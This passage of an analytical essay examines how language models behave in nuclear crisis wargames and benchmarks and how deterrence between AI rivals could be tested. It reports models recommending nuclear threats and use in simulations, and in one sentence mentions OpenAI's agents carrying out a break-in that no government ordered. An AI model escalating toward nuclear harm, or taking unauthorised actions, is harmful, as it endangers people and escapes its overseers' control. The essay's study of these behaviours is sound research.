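At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, and 76% included a threat of strategic nuclear attack. The 95% figure may overstate actual use, because Payne's scale ranks threats against cities above tactical strikes, so such threats may count as crossing the threshold. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear move. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when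 losing.

Opponents seldom backed down after a threat. Payne counted 285 conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. When a model crossed the tactical threshold, its opponent de-escalated 14% or 18% of the time (the paper gives both figures). These rates need to be compared with the rate on turns when nobody made a threat. A rate of 15% on those turns would mean the threats helped, while 40% would mean they made matters worse.

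GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all of its games with a deadline, compared with 17% of those without one. In one game, Claude was about a point from victory on the second-to-last turn and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

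The deadlines may not have caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges. The games without deadlines concerned alliances and rising powers. Those with deadlines included one in which a rival was plotting to overthrow the government and another in which a rival was preparing a nuclear attack. The prompt for the second included the sentence "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate," which was a reason to strike early with or without a deadline.

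Payne also argues that credibility can speed up escalation. When Claude played itself, each side found the other highly credible, and the game reached the nuclear level by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game per pair, the models' different habits explain the results at least as well as credibility does.

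GPT-5.2's defeats in the games without deadlines are easier to reconcile with deterrence theory. It had more usable nuclear power than its opponents, but they came to predict that it would show restraint and exploited this. This fits the basic inequality, in which even a large C does not deter if q is close to zero.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules gave the models little reason to be deterred. When both sides used tactical nuclear weapons, each lost about 23% of its conventional forces per turn, but the side that escalated further still gained territory. Threatening cities gained less territory before either side had used a nuclear weapon than after, so both sides had a reason to use one. The models didn't see the numerical scale, but they knew that territory decided the winner.

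Most games ended as soon as one side had a five-point lead, so a state that won with a nuclear strike never faced retaliation, even if its rival had a second-strike capability. The models did write about the danger of retaliation, so they had some reason to hold back. But a game that a nuclear attacker can win before its rival responds is a poor test of mutual assured destruction.

League and Dawson (2026), researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got very different results from a different game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They put two nuclear-armed states into a border crisis and let the models set their own goals and describe their own moves. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when that side also received an explicit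 objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they can't say whether the goal, the free choice of moves or something else explains why their results differ from Payne's. But their games suggest that nuclear escalation isn't a fixed trait of language models. The simulations in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also support this. Nuclear use in them was usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining, whereas every one of Payne's games had a winner.

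### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead of long games for the benchmark published in August 2026. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, or starting one. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

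In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

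Part of the gap between this and Payne's 95% comes from counting turns rather than games. A model that chose nuclear use on 2% of turns would do so at least once in 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16), and Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. But GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and crossed Payne's tactical threshold in 64% of its games, so counting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The rules, the pressure of a continuing contest and the inclusion of some threats in Payne's figure could account for the rest.

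The models' answers also varied between runs. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also recommended nuclear use most often.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than the added pressure did. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States in otherwise identical situations. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised this share significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries a bias, because some may reflect real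 policy. In a follow-up check, for instance, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

The fixed options sometimes left out the answer a model would have chosen. In the same check, the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the prompts. Models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and each time they proposed to cooperate on conditions. Arms control usually involves this sort of bargain, which a yes-or-no question leaves out. GLM and Gemini, which refused to cooperate in about 70% of their original answers, may therefore be less opposed to agreements than that figure suggests.

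These studies don't show whether models have become more cautious since 2024, because each used a different task. Rivera and colleagues found nuclear use in rare cases, Payne found it in nearly every game, and there was very little in the benchmark. The studies more consistently found that models are unpredictable. Rivera and colleagues saw no reliable pattern in when models escalated, and two years later newer models still often changed their answers when asked the same question again.

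### Players who have read the theory

Payne reports strong support for several theories of international relations, including Schelling's ideas about commitment. But language models learn from text, and the works of Schelling, Jervis and their critics have been in print for decades. A model that writes about credibility or a "madman" strategy may be repeating the theory, so its agreement is not independent evidence that real leaders behave that way.

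Some of the support came from the prompts. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but Payne's instructions had described its leader as unpredictable and given to "bravado", a word Gemini repeated. Models also wrote of an opportunity that might not come again, which Payne counts as support for power transition theory, a theory about rising and declining states. But Claude noted in its reasoning that the scenario had described the opportunity that way.

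Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think the available texts push models towards escalation. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts for private meetings that are missing from the texts. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why League and Dawson's models reached peaceful outcomes until one side was given a goal. In another game, League and Dawson did see a model reproduce history, with France invading Russia in 1812 whatever the situation.

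Running a model more times doesn't correct a systematic error. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Using several models may not help either, because they may share an error if they were trained on the same texts.

Most scholarship warned that vulnerable command systems would encourage early nuclear use, but in Schneider's wargames the teams with vulnerable systems became more cautious. People in wargames have often read the deterrence literature too, so a result that contradicts it is better evidence than one that agrees, because the players can't have copied it from the standard argument.

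Human players, like models, lose nothing if their imaginary country is destroyed, so they may be bolder than real leaders. League and Dawson also note that games encourage people to act when a real government might wait. But people brought some of their reluctance to use nuclear weapons into the game. One of Schneider's players reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal", whereas Payne's models had no colleagues to overrule them.

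Schneider's and Payne's games differed too much for their rates of nuclear use, 9% of Schneider's teams in the harsher scenario and 95% in Payne's study, to show that models are ten times as dangerous as people. Each human team wrote a single plan and gained no territory by escalating, while the models fought over many turns under rules that rewarded escalation. The benchmark can't show whether models are more dangerous than people either, because no human experts answered its questions.

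### Advising leaders and predicting states

Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data on language models and very little on how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That seems right for now because, unlike a government, a model has no cities to lose, rival agencies to satisfy or army that may not obey, unless somebody writes them into the prompt. The games also start with a crisis, so, like historical studies of crises, they leave out general deterrence. We might learn more about why most states never issue a challenge from a simulation that began years earlier, with no dispute and no instruction to win.

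The same studies are more useful as tests of models as possible advisers. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use. Under all of those promises, an official could still ask a model to list the options. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of its answers to a question. An official who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but if five officials each ask once, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one will. Each official may assume the model would give the same answer every time.

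The differences between countries could also matter in a crisis. The benchmark asked models to advise North Korea, not to predict what it would do. But if a model's predictions followed the same pattern, an American official who used it to interpret North Korean behaviour might get a more alarming answer than the evidence justified. That would raise the official's estimate of the chance of attack and increase the pressure to strike first.

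The harm bad advice would do depends on who receives it. The West Point cadets resisted most of an AI's wrong advice, but they were identifying aircraft, not deciding whether to threaten a nuclear war. Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark included a person who could accept or reject the model's advice, so they measure the advice but not its effect on a leader.

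## What observations would show that deterrence works, or fails, between AI rivals?

The United States and China will go through their AI rivalry only once, so researchers can't rerun it with one condition changed, as they can with a wargame. Much of what matters will also happen out of outsiders' sight. Both are good reasons to write down now which events would count against each claim, because theorists can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Five claims from the debates over sabotage, automation and speed are specific enough to test.

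| Claim | What would count against it | Data needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state slows a visible dash for superintelligence because it fears sabotage | It expects sabotage and carries on at full speed | The project's progress and its leaders' expectations | Costs, chip shortages or safety worries could also slow it |
| States with insecure second strikes automate more | States with secure forces automate just as much | Dated descriptions of each state's warning and launch systems | Secrecy, and only nine nuclear-armed states |
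| Shorter decision times raise escalation | Tight deadlines make no difference in a large experiment | Games that differ only in the time allowed | Players don't risk real cities |
| Each side's AI investment responds to the other's | Investment follows customer demand whatever the rival spends | Spending in both countries, by company and purpose | Commercial motives push both countries the same way |
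| Rivals believe automated threats | Officials think retaliation no likelier than if a person were in charge | Officials' private estimates | Governments hide both their software and their beliefs |

The claim about decision times is the easiest to test, because researchers can assign deadlines at random. The claim about sabotage is much harder to test. If a state raced ahead without expecting sabotage, that would not count against the claim, because the threat can only deter a government that expects it to be carried out. If a state slowed down, that would support the claim only if its leaders feared an attack more than, say, running out of money. The best evidence would be minutes of meetings held before the slowdown in which officials discuss a rival's preparations for sabotage and cut the project back because of them.

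### What outsiders can count

The physical infrastructure behind AI is fairly easy to observe. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require operators to produce logs of how they used their chips. Listed companies also publish their capital spending, but usually not how much of it goes on training new models rather than serving customers.

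Outsiders can test the abilities of any model on public sale. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

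The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could really be between about 4 and 23 hours. Benchmarks may also overstate what models can do in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons for tasks that models complete 80% of the time with data on real work inside two AI companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

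Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference anywhere on the scale. A higher score probably means a better model, but nobody can say how much better. If he is right, equations that add or subtract "capability" would not work.

It does less harm to measurements of how far one developer trails another in time, because those depend only on the order of the scores. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public proprietary model first matched the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had estimated that open models generally lagged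 by about 4.4 months.

Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days of the lag are the time that had passed since then. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, then drops. A researcher who compared the lag before and after a government's threat could easily mistake this cycle for an effect of the threat.

### What stays hidden

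Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This gap matters most for MAIM, which concerns a project its owner has strong reasons to keep secret. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, goes further and argues that outsiders cannot tell who is ahead and depend on figures from people with a financial stake in them. That claim is too strong for public models, which independent groups test regularly, but it is nearly true of unreleased ones.

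Even an invited inspector may learn less than a rival would want to know. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

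MAIM's red line is the automation of AI research, so this is about the closest we have to a measurement of it. Even people the company had given access could not tell whether progress had sped up by a third or tripled. A foreign intelligence agency would probably do worse, and it would also have to guess what the company and its government planned to do next.

Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads emitted. Inspectors have no comparable way to determine whether a model is dangerous. They also can't count models as they would missiles, because a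 model can be copied while the original stays in place.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides also discussed on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept.

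Invented figures show what the two sides were arguing about. If 70 tremors a year were ambiguous and one of them was a secret test, seven random inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it, and three would have a 4% chance. If five of the 70 were secret tests, seven inspections would have a 42% chance of catching at least one, and three would have a 20% chance. Either number of inspections might deter a country that needed a long series of tests, but would do little about a single test. A dash for superintelligence may need only a single training run. The negotiators never agreed on a number of inspections, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

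Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size before starting it. Inspectors would compare records from the chips with an inventory of who owned them. The agreement would only give each side some warning, without limiting anyone's AI, so it might be easier to reach than one that set limits.

He argues that the problems of verification make each other worse. Governments limit inspectors' access to protect their secrets, but those limits leave doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. Better AI analysis doesn't resolve this, because a system that detects more violations in a log will also extract more secrets from it. The redactions at Anthropic are a small example of this trade-off, since the most reassuring evidence was also the most useful to a competitor.

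Daley's bargain also depends on neither side expecting a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that did expect this would have little reason to warn its rival, so monitoring would produce the least data in the situation that MAIM describes.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more hopeful, arguing that governments can constrain AI development in ways that independent auditors can check. Whether this would reassure a rival depends on who the auditors are. Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, complain that people who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, whereas arms control treaties let rivals check on each other. An American audit of an American company might satisfy the US government but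 do nothing to reduce China's suspicion.

Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political rather than technical. For AI, the technology is also an obstacle because it isn't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is idle much more easily than they can establish what a busy one is computing.

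### A Richardson test for AI investment

Spending is among the things outsiders can count, so researchers could adapt Richardson's equations to ask whether each country's AI investment responds to the other's. Each country would need its own equation. For the United States it might be

ΔX = kY − aX + cD + g

X and Y are American and Chinese AI investment at the start of a period, and ΔX is the American increase during it. As before, k measures the reaction to the rival, a measures the burden of existing spending, and g measures any constant pressure to invest. The new term, cD, represents customers' demand for AI. If k and its Chinese counterpart were clearly above zero, the two countries would be reacting to each other. If both were close to zero with demand included, the increases would reflect an investment boom rather than an arms race.

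The trouble is that a boom can look exactly like a race. Suppose that neither country pays any attention to the other, and that companies in both simply follow a market that doubles every year:

| Year | American investment | Chinese investment | American increase over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| 3 | 400 | 80 | 400 |

The American increase is always five times Chinese investment. On a graph the points would form a perfectly straight line, even straighter than the one Richardson found for 1909–13, and a careless researcher would conclude that k was 5 when its true value is zero. Adding demand to the equation won't help if demand also doubles every year, because the researcher then can't separate its effect from that of Chinese investment.

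Earlier arms races had less of this problem because battleships and hydrogen bombs had no consumer market. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are driving AI. Companies' stated motives are weak evidence, because a company that wants subsidies or lighter regulation has a reason to talk about China whether or not China affects its plans.

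Researchers could learn more from events that affect only one country. If a chip shortage suddenly cut Chinese investment, American companies that were racing China should invest less, while those serving American customers should keep investing as before. Researchers could also compare how an American company responds to spending by American and Chinese competitors. If it responds as strongly to both, it is probably just competing for business. They could also study military AI budgets separately, since customers matter less there, though much of that spending is secret and armed forces also buy commercial models.

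All of this would take time, because quarterly accounts from the start of 2023 to September 2026 give only 14 increases from which to estimate four coefficients. Even a convincing result would cover only investment, so it would not show the large gain a country could make by copying its rival's best model without a jump in its own investment.

### Five quiet years

If the United States and China avoid a conflict over AI for the next five years, that would be very little evidence that deterrence works, because five years is a short time. Supporters of deterrence would still be tempted to credit it for the peace.

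Suppose one analyst puts the risk of such a conflict at 2% a year and another puts it at 0.5%. The chance of five years without one is 90% on the first estimate (0.98^5) and 98% on the second (0.995^5), so five quiet years are only about 1.08 times as likely if the second analyst is right. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally plausible should now give the second a probability of 52%.

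It would take almost 200 years without a conflict for the evidence to favour an annual risk of 0.5% over one of 2% by 20 to 1. A single year with a conflict would be four times as likely under the higher risk, which is enough to cancel the evidence from about 90 quiet years. Even strong evidence for the lower risk wouldn't explain it, because the risk might be low due to deterrence or because neither government had ever thought of attacking.

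Researchers could learn much more from events that happen more often than wars. If one theory predicted an average of one serious attempt to sabotage an AI project every year, and another predicted one every four years, the chance of seeing none in five years would be 0.7% under the first and 29% under the second. Five years without an attempt would favour the second theory by about 43 to 1.

But someone has to notice sabotage attempts and report them. A company may not want to disclose one, and a sabotaged training run can look like an ordinary bug. Observers also need to know what caused an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in that no government had ordered, but a rival might have misread it as a state's attack.

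### How long can a test last?

The calculation for five quiet years also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe of AI. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year and about a hundred-thousandfold in five. The five-year figure isn't meant literally, but it shows that the first and fifth years wouldn't be observations of the same rivalry.

A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. So we can't tell from the trend how much more dangerous each year will be than the one before, only that the models will be different.

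Every slow study will describe outdated AI. A team that takes two years to design a wargame, recruit players and publish the results will report on AI whose time horizon is about a hundredth of the newest models'. The findings about people may still hold, but those about the AI would need to be checked again.

When progress is faster, the same lag also means a larger gap in capability, so a rival could stay the same number of months behind and still have more to fear. Mozilla found that horizons for closed models were doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months meant that the leader could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. At METR's newer rate, the same lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long.

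The lag may also determine how long a test of the sabotage claim would last. If Kimi's 93 days fairly measure China's lag, Chinese leaders would have about three months to notice an American dash, decide that it was dangerous and act before their own companies reached the same point. If they did nothing, they might have been afraid of retaliation, unaware of the dash, or content to catch up. The real interval could be longer or shorter, since both countries may have private models that Raschka couldn't count, and a company that had automated its research might become harder to catch.

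This test may come soon. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress, now all expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones, unless someone deliberately slows development. Naam's figures from inside the companies give reason to doubt that date. But if the forecast is even roughly right, there will be only one test of MAIM's central prediction, and no time to agree on how to judge it once it has started.

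Researchers have more time to test claims about nuclear forces. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that nuclear risk depends less on how fast AI advances than on how fast armed forces can absorb it, and that this is slow enough that agreements reached now could stay relevant for years. Research findings should stay relevant too. A 2026 description of a country's early-warning system may still be roughly accurate in 2029, so researchers can wait for better data to test the claim that vulnerable states automate more, but not to test the claim about sabotage.

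### Studies that could start now

The easiest step is for people on each side of the argument to register their predictions in advance. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, did this for AI progress. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, which looks close to her original median, but METR had switched to new and harder tasks. Because Cotra had given numbers, readers could see that she had changed her mind and by how much. Her example also shows that forecasters should specify which measure will settle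 a forecast and what happens if that measure is replaced.

A forecast about deterrence could take the same form. Suppose a supporter of MAIM gives a 70% chance that China will threaten or attempt sabotage within six months of an American company announcing that AI does all its research, and a critic gives 20%. The evidence would favour the supporter by 3.5 to 1 if China does so, and the critic by about 2.7 to 1 if it doesn't. Either result would be far stronger evidence than five uneventful years. This would test only whether rivals are willing to act, so the two should also register what they expect the American company to do in response to a threat.

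Intelligence agencies know more than academics but can't publish their forecasts. They could instead publish a hash of each forecast, a short code computed from its text. When they released the forecast decades later, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text hadn't changed.

To test the claim about decision times, researchers could run the same crisis game with teams of people, AI models, and teams of people advised by a model. Half of each group would get an hour per move and half would get ten minutes. All would have the same rules for winning and the same story, whereas the story varied in Payne's games. Including advised teams matters because a model's advice may do more or less damage after teammates have argued about it.

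Such games would need many players. If 10% of unhurried teams used nuclear weapons and 20% of hurried ones did, an experiment would need about 200 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five people in a team, that is 2,000 players for the human teams alone, over three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited. Scoring how far each team escalated, rather than only whether it used nuclear weapons, would probably reduce the number of players needed. Models are cheap enough to run through thousands of games first, and researchers could then publish the models' results as a forecast of what people will do. If the forecast was wrong, they would know not to use models as substitutes for people in that kind of crisis.

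Researchers could also confront the same teams with an automated threat like the one in the Estonia experiments, and randomly vary how sure each team's intelligence services were that the machine was on.

Testing Horowitz's prediction about insecure second strikes requires comparing the nuclear-armed states, and there are only nine. Suppose researchers picked the three with the least secure forces, and these were also the three that had automated most. This would happen by chance only once in 84 times, which is respectable evidence. If only two of the three matched, a result at least that good would occur by chance 23% of the time. Misjudging a single country could therefore decide the outcome, so one team should rate security and another should rate automation, without seeing each other's work.

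Even a perfect match could reflect autocrats' distrust of their officers. Stronger evidence would come from following each state over time to see whether it automates more after a rival improves its surveillance. Perry World House notes that governments readily disavow algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves but have made no formal commitments to renounce them, so researchers should record what states build and test as well as what they promise.

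Some answers will not be available until governments open their archives. Soviet officials took thirty years to disclose that they had short-range nuclear warheads in Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis. Historians of an AI crisis will also need to know which version of a model advised the government, what officials typed, and every answer they received, including those they ignored. These records would have to be kept at the time, because a model may answer differently if asked again later.

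Companies will hold much of this material, and they don't have to preserve it for historians as a government department might. Legislators could require them to deposit it under seal. METR and Anthropic could start by depositing the full version of their October assessment. Details that would help a competitor in 2026 will probably have little commercial value in ten years, but they could still show how close Anthropic was to the point at which, according to MAIM, a rival would attack.
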